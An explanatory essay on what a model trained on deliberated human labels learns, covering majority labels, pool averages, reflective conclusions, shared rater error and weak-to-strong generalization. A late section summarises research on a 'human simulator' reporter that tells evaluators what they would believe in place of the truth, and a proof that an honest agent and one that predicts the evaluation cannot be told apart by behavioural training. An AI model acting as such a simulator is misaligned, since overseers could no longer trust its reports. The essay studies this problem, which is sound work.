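# Agreement with Raters and Reflective Judgment: What a Model Trained on Deliberated Labels Has Learned

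## Four things a model's answers can agree with

When people say an AI model "matches human judgment", they usually mean that its answers agree with answers people gave to the same questions. For example, developers ask people whether a politician's statement is true or whether an act is wrong, then train the model on some of the answers and test it on the rest. A person who supplies these answers is a *rater*, and the population a study draws its raters from is the *rater pool*. A *deliberated label* is an answer that a rater gave after time to think, research or discuss.

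A model that scores well on deliberated labels may seem to have learned what people would conclude on reflection. The score may show something weaker, because "human judgment" can stand for any of these:

- the *majority label*, the answer that most raters of an item gave;
- an *individual verdict*, the answer of one particular person, stable enough that she would give it again if asked again;
- the *pool average*, the mean answer that the whole rater pool would give under the conditions of the study;
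- the *reflective conclusion*, what a person or group would judge with full information, sound reasoning and enough time.

Researchers can count a majority, ask one person twice, and estimate a pool's average from a sample. They cannot observe a reflective conclusion, because nobody has ever judged under the conditions it requires. This matters most where developers hope for more than agreement with raters. In *Justice After Identity*, a draft paper on language models and theories of justice, Neuman (2026) argues that training a system to win a rater pool's approval aligns it with the rating procedure, and not necessarily with justice.

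### Notation

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) treats a person's answer as a function of the question, the person and the time allowed. The answer $h(x,u,t)$ is the probability that rater $u$ assigns to "yes" on item $x$ when allowed time $t$. Let $T$ be the longest time a study allows, and $U$ the rater pool.

The majority label $m(x)$ is 1 if $h(x,u,T) > 0.5$ for more than half of the raters who judged $x$, and 0 if $h(x,u,T) < 0.5$ for more than half. Ties need a separate rule. The label depends only on which side of 0.5 each rater's value falls, not on how far from 0.5 it is.

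The individual verdict is $v(x,u) = h(x,u,T)$, provided $u$ would give roughly the same answer again. If Alice says 0.1 on Monday and 0.7 on Friday without learning anything in between, she has no verdict on that item for a model to match.

The pool average is

$$a(x) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} h(x,u,T).$$

The sum runs over everyone in the pool, but a study usually records answers from only a few of them per item, so the mean of those answers is an estimate of $a(x)$.

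$r(x,u)$ denotes the reflective conclusion for a person $u$, and $r(x,G)$ denotes the one for a group $G$. No formula derives either from $h$. In particular, $r(x,u)$ can't be defined as the value that $h(x,u,t)$ approaches as $t$ grows, because a person given more time may still miss a fact or keep reasoning badly. *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides by Evans on the same project, used a target $h^*(x)$ that is easy to mistake for a reflective conclusion. It is Alice's judgment after long deliberation and research, for example five days of it. Because Alice actually gives this answer and a researcher could record it, in the notation here it is her individual verdict with a very large $T$.

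### Ten raters and an overlooked fact

Suppose the item is "A landlord evicts a tenant who is two months behind on the rent." Ten raters, who for simplicity make up the whole pool, each state how likely it is that the act is wrong. They take all the time they want, and each would give the same answer again next week. Six say 0.6, and the other four, including Alice, say 0.1. None of them saw a local news report that the landlord had promised in writing to wait for the money until spring. If they had read it, all ten would have said 0.9.

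| Quantity | Symbol | Value | As a yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | $m(x)$ | 1 | wrong |
| Alice's verdict | $v(x,\text{Alice})$ | 0.1 | not wrong |
| Pool average | $a(x)$ | 0.40 | not wrong |
| Reflective conclusion | $r(x,u)$, the same for all ten | 0.9 | wrong |

The pool average is $(6 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.1)/10 = 0.40$, an answer that no rater gave. It falls on the opposite side of the line from the majority label because the six raters at 0.6 were much closer to the line than the four at 0.1.

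If we reduce every answer to yes or no, only two of the six pairs agree: the majority label with the reflective conclusion, and the pool average with Alice's verdict. The pool average, Alice's verdict and the reflective conclusion are also probabilities, and the average is 0.3 from Alice's verdict and 0.5 from the reflective conclusion. A model could therefore reproduce Alice's verdict exactly and still be 0.8 away from what she would say if she knew about the promise.

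The majority got the reflective answer by luck, since the six leaned towards "wrong" for reasons unrelated to the promise, which they did not know about. Imagine the unread news report had instead said that the tenant had already moved out and had asked the landlord to end the lease, and that learning this would move all ten raters to 0.05. The reflective conclusion would then be "not wrong", but the raters' original answers would be the same and the majority label would still be "wrong". No calculation on those answers could therefore give 0.9 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

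In either story the raters made a *shared error*, a mistake that many raters make in the same direction. Averaging cancels mistakes that fall on both sides of the right answer, but not a shared error. Adding a thousand more raters from a pool that had not read the report would only give a more precise estimate of 0.40. For related reasons, a developer cannot tell from a good score on held-out labels alone which of the four quantities a model has learned.

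### How deliberated labels are made

The simplest method is to record answers at set times. Evans and colleagues showed volunteers a question, recorded a quick first answer, and let them revise it twice after more time. For estimation questions (is a blue whale lighter than 50,000 kg?) the intervals were 15 seconds, a further 60 and a further 180. For political statements they were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. This gives $h(x,u,t)$ at three values of $t$ for the same person and item, which shows how the answer changes. Evans's slides give an invented example using a claim by Mitt Romney that he had cut the government of Massachusetts. Alice gives the claim a probability of 50% after 20 seconds, 40% after 60, 20% after 320, 25% after 540, and 0% after her long deliberation. Bob's probability rises from 55% to 70%. The prediction target is still Alice's final answer, and Bob's answers are used only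 as evidence about it.

Deliberation can also include research. The volunteers could use a search engine for the political statements but not for the estimation questions, because looking up the answers would have made those trivial. Some tasks also call for discussion. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, the research organisation that worked with Evans, describes slow judgments as the product of thinking, research and discussion with experts, and estimates that one could take five hours. Discussion takes time, and although raters who confer can correct each other, they can also all adopt one confident person's mistake.

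Where raters still disagree, a project may send the item to adjudication, where a senior rater or a panel reads the conflicting answers and settles on one. The result often goes into the dataset as the "gold" label or the "ground truth", though in the terms used here it is usually somebody's verdict. For example, the official ratings of the political statements used by Evans and colleagues came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They described such a rating as an especially slow judgment by an expert, and Evans adds in his slides that some of the expert labels are wrong.

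The recorded $t$ is also only a time limit, not a measure of effort. Volunteers could stop early, and a "slow" answer to a very easy or very hard question might take half a minute. Many older datasets don't include even the limit. Peer-review scores for academic papers are deliberated labels of a sort, but they come with no record of whether the reviewer spent ten minutes or two hours.

Researchers want deliberated judgments because training on quick ones can reward the wrong thing. Evans and colleagues give the example of a student looking for video lectures. Clicks and likes reflect fast judgments, so they can favor a lecture that looks useful at a glance but is full of errors that another student would find by tracking down the sources. The student wants recommendations based on that more careful checking. They also had a reason from AI safety. One proposal for controlling powerful systems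 is to have them decide as a human would at every step. Evans and colleagues think this is promising only if the system imitates careful human decisions. Evans's slides add that a system optimized for easily collected signals might do well by slow judgments at first but would eventually diverge from them. These are reasons to prefer $h(x,u,T)$ to $h(x,u,t)$ at small $t$, but they don't show that $h(x,u,T)$ has reached $r(x,u)$.

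### Two definitions of a reflective conclusion

"Full information, sound reasoning and enough time" is a loose description, and moral philosophers have two main ways of tightening it.

The philosopher John Rawls proposed *reflective equilibrium* as a method for justifying moral views. A person starts from her considered judgments, those she makes when she is reasonably well informed, calm, and has nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for general principles that would account for them, and where a principle and a judgment clash, she revises one or the other until they fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, a narrow version of the method permits only small changes to the starting judgments. In the wide version, which Rawls endorsed, she weighs every set of principles she might plausibly adopt and all the relevant arguments for them,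 so she could end up abandoning any starting judgment. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever complete this process. An earlier version of the entry describes the best equilibrium as one whose parts she is no longer inclined to revise. Critics have found the method vague, and Beisbart, Betz and Brun's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* responds with a formal model built from an agent's commitments and a theory meant to systematize them. On this definition, $r(x,u)$ is the answer to $x$ that $u$ would hold in wide equilibrium. A deliberated label is at best one of the considered judgments that $u$ starts from.

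The *ideal-adviser account* starts from a person's desires and asks what a fully informed double would *advise* that person to want. A LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author uses two cases to show why neither the person's own desires nor the double's are a reliable guide to the person's good. In the first, someone wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it holds water, but it holds bleach. In the second, a person who wants to see a film should look up the showing times, but her double already knows them and has no desire to look them up. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's version, in which we give a person A complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances and flawless instrumental reasoning. We then ask this improved A+ what he would want A to want if he found himself in A's place. Rosati (1995) named views of this type "Ideal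 Advisor" views and traced them from Henry Sidgwick through Rawls and Richard Brandt to Railton. For a labelled item, $r(x,u)$ is the answer that the improved $u$ would tell the actual $u$ to give.

Philosophers disagree about what idealizing is for. David Enoch's objection compares it to fixing a watch. We replace the battery because there is a correct time, whatever the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it noon, we would have no reason to service it. Similarly, improving someone's information before consulting her desires seems to assume a right answer that the desires merely track. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information can instead show a person what an option would really be like. A taster who cleans her palate between ice creams is finding out which flavour she likes, and nobody supposes that the right flavour is independent of her liking.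 Sobel's reply is convincing for ice cream and for much of a person's own good, which is the only subject he addresses, but it is less clear that it applies to whether an eviction is wrong. Either way, $r(x,u)$ is missing from the dataset. If Enoch is right, it would be evidence about some further fact, whereas if Sobel is right, it would settle the matter.

### One person's conclusion or a group's

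Both definitions can apply to a single person or to many. Adler sorts ideal-adviser accounts by whether the community of advisers has one member or can have several, and Railton's work contains both types. In it, what is good for Sue depends on what an idealized Sue would want for the actual Sue, while what is morally wrong depends on what people in general would disapprove of if they had full information and equal regard for everyone affected. Reflective equilibrium began as a method for one thinker, but Rawls later described a general form in which everyone's considered judgments affirm the same conception of justice. Probably the largest group proposed is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a goal for a superintelligent AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that would do what existing humans would want if they knew what the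 AI knew and could think as fast as it does, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things.

In the landlord example the choice makes no difference, because the news report takes all ten raters to 0.9. Suppose instead that it takes the six to 0.9 and Alice's four only to 0.2. Then $r(x,\text{Alice})$ is 0.2, but $r(x,G)$ has no value until someone chooses a rule for combining the ten. The mean would be 0.62, and a vote would return "wrong". Adler, who works with rankings of options rather than probabilities, shows that few rules meet some modest-looking requirements, including that every adviser counts equally. If the idealized advisers may disagree in any way and there are more than two options, only one rule is left, and it leaves two options unranked if even one adviser ranks them in the opposite order from another.

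Even one person may lack a unique reflective conclusion. Rawls allowed that a person's starting point and the course of her reflection can affect what she concludes. Sobel argued in 1994 that ideal advisers face a similar difficulty, because a person's outlook changes over her life, giving her many idealized selves whose advice may conflict. How much people converge when they reflect is an empirical question. If they don't converge on some items, "the model matches our reflective conclusion" is false for those items because there is no such conclusion to match.

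## What held-out accuracy on deliberated labels shows and what it leaves undecided

Developers usually test a model on labels that they kept out of its training data, and *held-out accuracy* is how often the model matches them. If accuracy is high, the model must have learned something general about how the raters answer, because it never saw those labels. Which of the four quantities it has learned depends partly on how the developers compute the score, but no score computed from the raters' answers alone can distinguish the reflective conclusion from a mistake that the raters share.

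### Which model gets the best score

When raters give probabilities, developers often score a model by squared error, where lower is better. Let $f(x)$ be the model's prediction for item $x$, and let $y$ be the held-out label, which comes from a rater drawn at random from the pool. The gap between them splits into a step from the prediction to the pool average and a step from the pool average to the label:

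$$f(x)-y = \big(f(x)-a(x)\big) + \big(a(x)-y\big).$$

If we square this and average over raters, the cross term $2(f(x)-a(x))(a(x)-y)$ vanishes, because $a(x)$ is the mean of $y$ and the prediction stays the same whichever rater supplies the label. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big] = \big(f(x)-a(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y\mid x).$$

The variance comes from differences between raters and any day-to-day changes in one rater's answers. The model can't change this variance and can only reduce the distance between its prediction and the pool average. The best-scoring prediction is therefore the pool average.

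In the landlord example, the pool average is 0.40 and the variance is $(6 \times 0.2^2 + 4 \times 0.3^2)/10 = 0.06$, so a model that predicts 0.40 has an expected squared error of 0.06. The error rises to 0.15 if the model predicts Alice's verdict of 0.1, and to 0.31 if it predicts the reflective conclusion of 0.9.

Many datasets record only yes or no, and developers count how often the model matches the labels. This is 0-1 loss, where a match has a loss of 0 and a miss has a loss of 1. If a share $p(x)$ of the pool says yes, a model that answers yes misses with probability $1-p(x)$, and one that answers no misses with probability $p(x)$. The best answer is therefore the majority label. For the landlord, that is "wrong", with a miss rate of 40%. Squared error on the same labels would have a third target, the share of 0.6 who say yes. Comparisons between pairs of answers have yet another target,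 related to the Borda count, which ranks an answer by how often it beats the others.

Improving a model on one of these targets can make it worse on the other. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a toy dataset in which raters split 70 to 30 on one cluster of points, and adjusted a model's confidence with temperature scaling, a standard correction. When they fitted the correction to majority labels, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on those labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%. Measured against labels drawn from the raters' actual split, the gap rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. Fitting to majority labels had made the model more confident in the majority answer, so its confidence was a worse guide to what a randomly chosen rater would say.

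### Why shared error drops out of the score

So far the reflective conclusion has not appeared in the mathematics at all. To bring it in, suppose the group has one, write it as $r(x)$ for short, and let $s(x)$ be whatever separates it from the pool average:

$$a(x) = r(x) + s(x).$$

For answers on a probability scale, $s(x)$ is the shared error. The expected score becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big] = \big(f(x)-r(x)-s(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y\mid x).$$

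Only the sum $r(x)+s(x)$ affects the labels and therefore each model's score, so adding 0.2 to $r(x)$ and subtracting 0.2 from $s(x)$ changes neither. In the landlord story, $r = 0.9$ and $s = -0.50$ for the version with the broken promise, while $r = 0.05$ and $s = +0.35$ for the version in which the tenant had asked to leave. Both versions add up to 0.40.

A model that predicts the reflective conclusion has an expected error $s(x)^2$ above the minimum, and the best-scoring model's squared distance from the reflective conclusion is also $s(x)^2$. Models with equal scores can differ in how close they are to the reflective conclusion. Predictions of 0.30 and 0.50 are both 0.10 from the pool average, so they have the same expected error, but in the broken-promise version 0.50 is much closer to the reflective conclusion.

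In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove a result of this kind for a student model that learns from several imperfect "supervisors", which may be people, other models or hand-written rules. If we add any function to the true target and subtract it from every supervisor's error, the labels stay the same. Disagreement between supervisors therefore shows how their errors differ, but not the error they share. Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical labels and identical trained students. A student trained on one supervisor's labels is worse than that supervisor in the first world and better in the second. The best weights for mixing the two supervisors also change, from 5/8 and 3/8 to 3/8 and 5/8. A developer could not work out which world she was in, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

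### The noise ceiling

A model cannot predict the random part of the labels, and this limits the score it can reach. The best possible score is called the *noise ceiling*. Under squared error it corresponds to the average variance of the labels, and under 0-1 loss to the average share of raters who give the majority answer. Developers need to know the ceiling to interpret a score, since 82% accuracy can look mediocre even when it is the maximum.

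The idea is common in neuroscience, where *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* describes how to estimate it by repeating an experiment. The part of the brain's response that repeats each time counts as signal, and the rest counts as noise. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* adapts the method to category labels, using how inconsistently people label the same stimuli. In both versions, a shared error counts as signal because it recurs in every repetition.

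*Statistical inference on representational geometries* defines the noise ceiling as an estimate of how well the "true (data-generating) model" would perform. With human labels, the data-generating process is the rater pool, including its mistakes. A model at the ceiling has therefore learned the pool's average or majority label about as well as any model could, and it may also have learned every error the raters share.

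### One hundred questions

Suppose a test has 100 two-option questions. On 80 clear questions, a randomly drawn rater gives the reflective answer with probability 0.85. On the other 20, which are misleading, the raters share an error, and the probability is 0.30. Within each question, raters answer independently.

A majority predictor always gives the answer that most of the pool would give. Against the label of one randomly drawn rater, it scores $0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.82$. A reflective predictor always gives the reflective answer and scores $0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.74$. The reflective predictor scores eight points lower even though it is right about all 100 questions and the majority predictor is wrong about 20.

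A natural response is to buy better labels by asking more raters per question and using the majority answer as the label.

| Raters behind each label | Majority predictor | Reflective predictor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| 5 | 94.6% | 81.1% | 13.5 points |
| 25 | 99.65% | 80.3% | 19.3 points |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 20 points |

With 25 raters, the majority is almost never wrong on a clear question, and on a misleading one it gives the reflective answer less than 2% of the time. The extra raters reduced noise, but the gap more than doubled. The reflective predictor's score falls slightly between 5 and 25 raters because the larger panel rarely gives the reflective answer to a misleading question by chance. A developer who saw 99.65% accuracy would conclude that the labels are clean and the model is nearly perfect. That would be true for predicting the majority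 label, but the model would still be wrong on every misleading question.

### When the majority does approach the reflective answer

There is a strong argument for trusting the average anyway. If raters' errors are independent and lean towards the right answer, a large enough group will almost always vote correctly. Nicolas de Condorcet proved this in 1785 for the case that *When the crowd gets it wrong* sets out: $N$ people vote on a question with one right answer, each is right with the same probability $q$, and they err independently. The majority is right with probability

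$$P_N = \sum_{k>N/2}^{N}\binom{N}{k}q^k(1-q)^{N-k},$$

and if $q$ is above 0.5, this approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The raters needn't be very good. With $q=0.6$, a panel of 25 is right about 85% of the time and a panel of 101 about 98%. At the 0.85 of the clear questions, 25 raters are enough for more than 99.99%.

The same holds for squared error. If errors on both sides of the reflective conclusion cancel, then $s(x)=0$, the pool average equals the reflective conclusion, and the best-scoring model is the one we wanted. Deliberation should help, since raters who have had time to check their facts are more likely to have an accuracy above 0.5. The model also doesn't need many raters per item, because it can combine what it learns from similar items. On the clear questions, a model trained on single labels could learn to be right every time, even though the raters were wrong 15% of the time.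 Its measured accuracy there would be only 85%, which understates how good it is.

*Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, which compared intuitive and analytical judgments, found that even two people's combined estimates were more accurate than one person's. Accuracy kept improving as crowds grew, but very little beyond 20 people.

The misleading questions break the theorem's condition that each person is more likely to be right than wrong. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* explains that when each person's chance of being right is below 0.5, the group's chance of being right approaches zero as the group grows.

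Across the test as a whole, the problem can also be described as a failure of independence. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* points out that Condorcet's theorem requires raters to be independent given the right answer, because competent raters who track the same truth will agree with each other. In the 100-question test, each rater is wrong 26% of the time overall. If two raters erred independently, both would be wrong on 6.8% of questions. They are both wrong on 11.6%, because one rater's mistake is a sign that the question is misleading. A researcher who knew only the overall accuracy of 74% and assumed independence would calculate that a majority of 25 raters gives the reflective answer 99.5% of the time, when the true figure is 80.3%.

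The dependence can matter even when it is small. *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions* uses a mathematical model of agents who gather evidence before deciding, and finds that modest correlations in the evidence can make a majority of early deciders less accurate than one randomly chosen agent.

We can't tell from the labels alone whether a question is misleading. Suppose 70% of raters say yes to a question. The reflective answer may be yes, with each rater having a 0.70 chance of giving it, or it may be no, with each rater having a 0.30 chance. We would expect the same votes in both cases, however many raters there were. To choose between them, we have to assume that people are usually right about questions like this one, and we can't get that assumption from the votes.

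### Models of the raters

Statisticians have more refined tools than a vote. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed estimating each rater's reliability and each item's true answer together, from the labels alone. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, write out a recent model of this family. Each item $i$ has a hidden true class $z_i$, and each rater $r$ has a confusion matrix $\pi_r[c,o]$, the probability that the rater reports $o$ when the truth is $c$. A strict rater and a careless one have different matrices. If $\mu_c$ is how common class $c$ is, the probability that item $i$ belongs to it is

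$$P(z_i=c \mid \text{labels}) \propto \mu_c \prod_{r}\pi_r[c,y_{ir}],$$

where $y_{ir}$ is rater $r$'s label. The algorithm starts from the majority labels, estimates how reliable each rater is against them, uses those reliabilities to revise the labels, and repeats until the numbers settle.

This can correct for a few careless or biased raters, since the labels of a rater who often disagrees with reliable colleagues lose weight. But the product in the formula treats raters as independent once the true class is fixed, so widespread agreement counts as evidence of truth. In the 100-question test, all the raters are equally reliable. The algorithm would start from the 25-rater majorities, calculate that raters agree with them about 82% of the time, and keep them all. It would label nearly all the misleading questions wrongly and overestimate the raters' accuracy. Bonagiri and colleagues prove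 that their scores become stable as items accumulate, but only if the model is "correctly specified and identifiable", a condition that a shared error violates.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they assess diagnostic tests without a definitive test to compare them with. *Integration of Distinct Analysis Strategies Improves Tissue-Trait Association Identification*, which applies their method to genetics, shows why at least three raters or tests are needed. With $K$ tests there are $2K+1$ unknown quantities and $2^K-1$ independent pieces of data, so two tests give three pieces of data for five unknowns, while three tests give seven for seven. The paper calls the independence assumption "uncheckable but usually justifiable". However, *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* warns that tests often measure the same biomarker,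 and that ignoring the resulting dependence biases the estimates. Raters who read the same newspaper may be dependent in a similar way.

With enough raters per question, a statistician could partly check a model of the raters. In the 100-question test, she would notice that votes split near 85 to 15 on some questions and near 70 to 30 on others, and could reject a model in which all questions are alike. But she couldn't learn from the votes whether the 70% majorities are wrong or raters are just right less often on those questions. Still, a flawed model of the raters may be better than none. In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence gave biased results, but they were much better than the results of treating a single imperfect test as the gold standard.

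### Patterned disagreement

A shared error can come from a small habit, such as overusing one label. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, measured how such habits distort held-out scores. Because nobody has the true labels for a real dataset, they simulated 3,000 items with known labels from five categories. They corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items, and tested it on the other 1,000. They scored the network against the corrupted labels, the only ones a real project would have, and against the true ones. They repeated this for 200 levels of corruption and summarized each with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two coders agree beyond chance. Computational linguists commonly treated a kappa of 0.8 as good and 0.67 as tolerable.

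When the simulated coder made random mistakes, the network was more accurate on the true labels than on the corrupted ones. It did not learn the noise, and some of its apparent errors were errors in the test labels. When the coder instead overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at low kappa its measured accuracy was higher than its accuracy on the true labels. If the features predicted the true labels very strongly, this inflation began only below a kappa of about 0.55. If the relationship between features and labels was moderate or strong, it began at kappa values the field considered tolerable, and if the relationship was weak, it could begin above 0.8.

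Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether two coders' labels are related on only the items where they disagree. Random mistakes should leave no relation, so finding one reveals a pattern that a model could learn. Finding no relation proves little, partly because projects often have too few items labelled twice. The test also misses any mistake that both coders make on the same item, since they agree on it.

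### Can a model learn more than its labels contain?

The argument so far has assumed that the model fits its labels. Large language models already know a great deal from earlier training, so a developer could object that labels only need to identify a task the model already understands. The model might then learn what the raters were trying to judge without learning their mistakes.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give good reason to take this seriously. They trained a small "weak" model on correct labels, had it label new items, and trained a much stronger model from the GPT-4 family on those imperfect labels. A third model, trained on correct labels, showed how well the strong model could do. They then computed the share of the performance gap that the strong model had recovered:

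$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}.$$

A student that only copied its supervisor would score 0. On 22 language datasets, including some on ethics, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess, students recovered almost nothing with the weakest supervisors and over 40% when the two models were closer in size. On the task closest to rating work, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the weak label, raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the two models differed most in size.

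So a model can learn more than its labels contain, but Burns and colleagues could see this only because they scored the students against the correct labels. Scores against the weak labels would have been misleading, because a student that agreed with its supervisor on every test item would have a perfect score and a PGR of 0. In a few of the settings where the confidence term worked best, the student agreed with the correct labels more often than with the weak model that supervised it.

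One of their experiments comes close to directly testing held-out accuracy as a guide. As training went on, students began to copy the weak model's errors, so it mattered when training stopped. On the language tasks, stopping when the student scored best against the weak labels recovered 10 percentage points less of the gap than stopping when it scored best against the correct labels. A developer with only the weak labels would have picked the worse version of the model.

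Later theory helps explain when students improve on their labels. In its review of earlier work, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a framework from 2024 that establishes a gain when the strong model is unable to fit the weak model's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) quotes an inequality from a related line of work, which ties the gain to how far the student departs from its teacher:

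$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{Misfit}-\varepsilon).$$

Misfit is how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels, and $\varepsilon$ is a slack term. The guaranteed improvement comes from the student's disagreement with the labels, though such results often assume that the student can represent the truth. Researchers still dispute the mechanism. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that other accounts rely on the student having greater capacity, stronger constraints on its training, or an early stop to training. It studies a case where teacher and student fit the same class of models and the student trains to convergence.

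The accuracy of a student trained on human labels depends on whether it can fit the raters' mistakes. In an example from Li and Cai, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both of two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the supervisors' large errors lie outside what the student can represent. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their supervisor's errors less, but they warn that future models will be very good at predicting what people think and say. A language model trained on human writing has seen many human misconceptions, so it may learn a rater pool's shared error much more easily than the odd mistakes of a smaller network.

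Weak-to-strong training works less well when labels contain systematic mistakes or items are unfamiliar. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) observes that most research assumes clean data, while real teachers and datasets often have systematic biases. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested students on data that differed from the training data and found that the simple method often left the student worse than its supervisors. They got better results by learning how much to trust each supervisor. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that even on ordinary data, students trained on weak labels still do worse than models trained on correct ones.

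### Reporting the truth and predicting the rater

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe two models that would be hard to tell apart in training. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. Some plans would leave the picture looking normal while a thief takes the diamond, and a good predictor would have to represent the theft somehow to predict the picture. The developers add a "reporter" that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on cases simple enough for people to judge.

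One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, translates the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. Another, the *human simulator*, predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that answer. Where people judge correctly, the two give the same answers and have identical training loss. Where people make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes and the direct translator doesn't.

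The 100-question test has the same structure. A model that reports the reflective answer and one that predicts the raters' majority score the same on the clear questions, but on the misleading ones the scores wrongly favor the model that predicts the majority. Christiano and colleagues, however, chose questions with plain factual answers, such as where a diamond is. A moral question may have no settled fact for a translator to report, and some groups may not have a single reflective conclusion either.

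Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An honest agent and one that predicts the evaluation can behave identically throughout training, so such a method can't distinguish them. Training could still produce an honest model, perhaps quite often if honest answers happen to be easier to learn, but a developer couldn't confirm this from the training scores.

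### What further evidence could help

Some of the missing evidence is cheap to collect, though each kind supports a different claim.

- Asking the same raters again shows whether they have individual verdicts. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes combining this with agreement between raters, which separates people who hold steady but different views from people who are unsure. A shared error would survive, since the raters would repeat it.
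- Giving raters a fact they missed, or much more time, shows which way their answers move. If the model's original answers were already closer to the revised judgments, that supports more than agreement with the first set of labels. The revised judgments are still deliberated labels, and may contain other mistakes.
- Labels from a source that is unlikely to share the pool's mistakes can separate $r(x)$ from $s(x)$ on the items they cover. Examples are later events that settle a factual question, or specialists with access to different information. Li and Cai show that such clean labels close the gap left by unlabelled data. In their setting, the number needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many differences between them remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's internal representation.
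- Independent checks do most good on items where the model disagrees with the majority. In the 100-question test, the reflective predictor disagrees on exactly the 20 misleading questions, and checking those would reveal more than checking all 80 clear ones. A majority predictor has no such items, so for that model the checks have to target questions where someone already suspects a shared error.
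- Researchers can look for patterns in the raters' disagreements. Reidsma and Carletta also recommend simulating the suspected kind of mistake to see how much it would inflate the score.
- Burns and colleagues suggest testing whether a model's answers are consistent with each other across many prompts. Inconsistency would count against the claim that the model has learned a reflective conclusion, but consistency is weaker evidence in its favour, because a model of a consistent but mistaken person would also pass.
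- Evidence from inside the model escapes the theorem of Friedl and colleagues, which concerns training methods that depend only on behaviour. Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the strong model's internal activations, using correct labels, and reached 72% accuracy on average. After they had first trained the model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, noticeably better than the model's own answers. The model's activations therefore held more of the right answer than its outputs did, though finding it still took correct labels.

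## The 2018 study of predicting slow judgments from fast ones

Evans and colleagues' 2018 study, a joint project of Ought and the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to predict people's slow judgments from their fast ones. Developers who train a model on human judgments rarely have the correct answers too. Evans and colleagues had them, so they could compare models that predicted people's answers with one that was given the correct answers. They concluded that their dataset was poorly suited to the task, and their reasons help to show which of the four claims such data can support.

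### What the models had to predict

Each model had to predict the answer a particular volunteer would give after the longest time allowed, whether or not that answer was right. In his slides, Evans responds to the objection that the target should be the truth by saying that he is ultimately interested in slow judgments that depend on preferences, which aren't objectively true or false. Factual questions were a convenient place to start. On the website where volunteers took part, Ought and its partners said their goal was to build systems that "predict human preferences after deliberation".

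Evans imagined an AI agent that takes the action a person would most approve of after, say, five days of thought. Nobody can spend five days on every action, so a model would have to predict the approval. Ought saw the task as practice for *iterated distillation and amplification*, a proposal in which people use AI tools to reach better judgments than they could alone, and developers then train a fast model to predict those judgments. Ought also wanted the predictions to stay well calibrated on unfamiliar questions, so that a system could detect when its predictions were likely to be unreliable and request guidance from a person.

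Slow judgments take a long time to collect, so the researchers proposed collecting a few of them along with many fast ones. A volunteer's first guess is evidence about her later answer. Other people's answers are evidence too, just as a film service can predict your rating from the ratings of people with similar taste. Computer scientists call this *collaborative filtering*.

### Questions, volunteers and hidden labels

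The first task used Fermi comparisons, which are estimation problems. One question asked whether the weight in pounds of \$600 in quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, is less than 328,000,000. A volunteer might work out that the coins weigh about 30 pounds, guess that Canada covers 4 million square miles, and multiply to get 120 million, so the answer is yes. The second task used statements by American politicians and journalists, such as Rob Portman's claim that Ohio had lost over 100,000 more jobs since the stimulus package. In both tasks, volunteers gave a probability and tried to minimise its squared error against the official answer.

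Participants gave a fast, a medium and a slow answer to each question, under the time limits described earlier. They gave the slow answer within four and a quarter minutes of seeing a Fermi question, and within eight minutes of seeing a PolitiFact statement.

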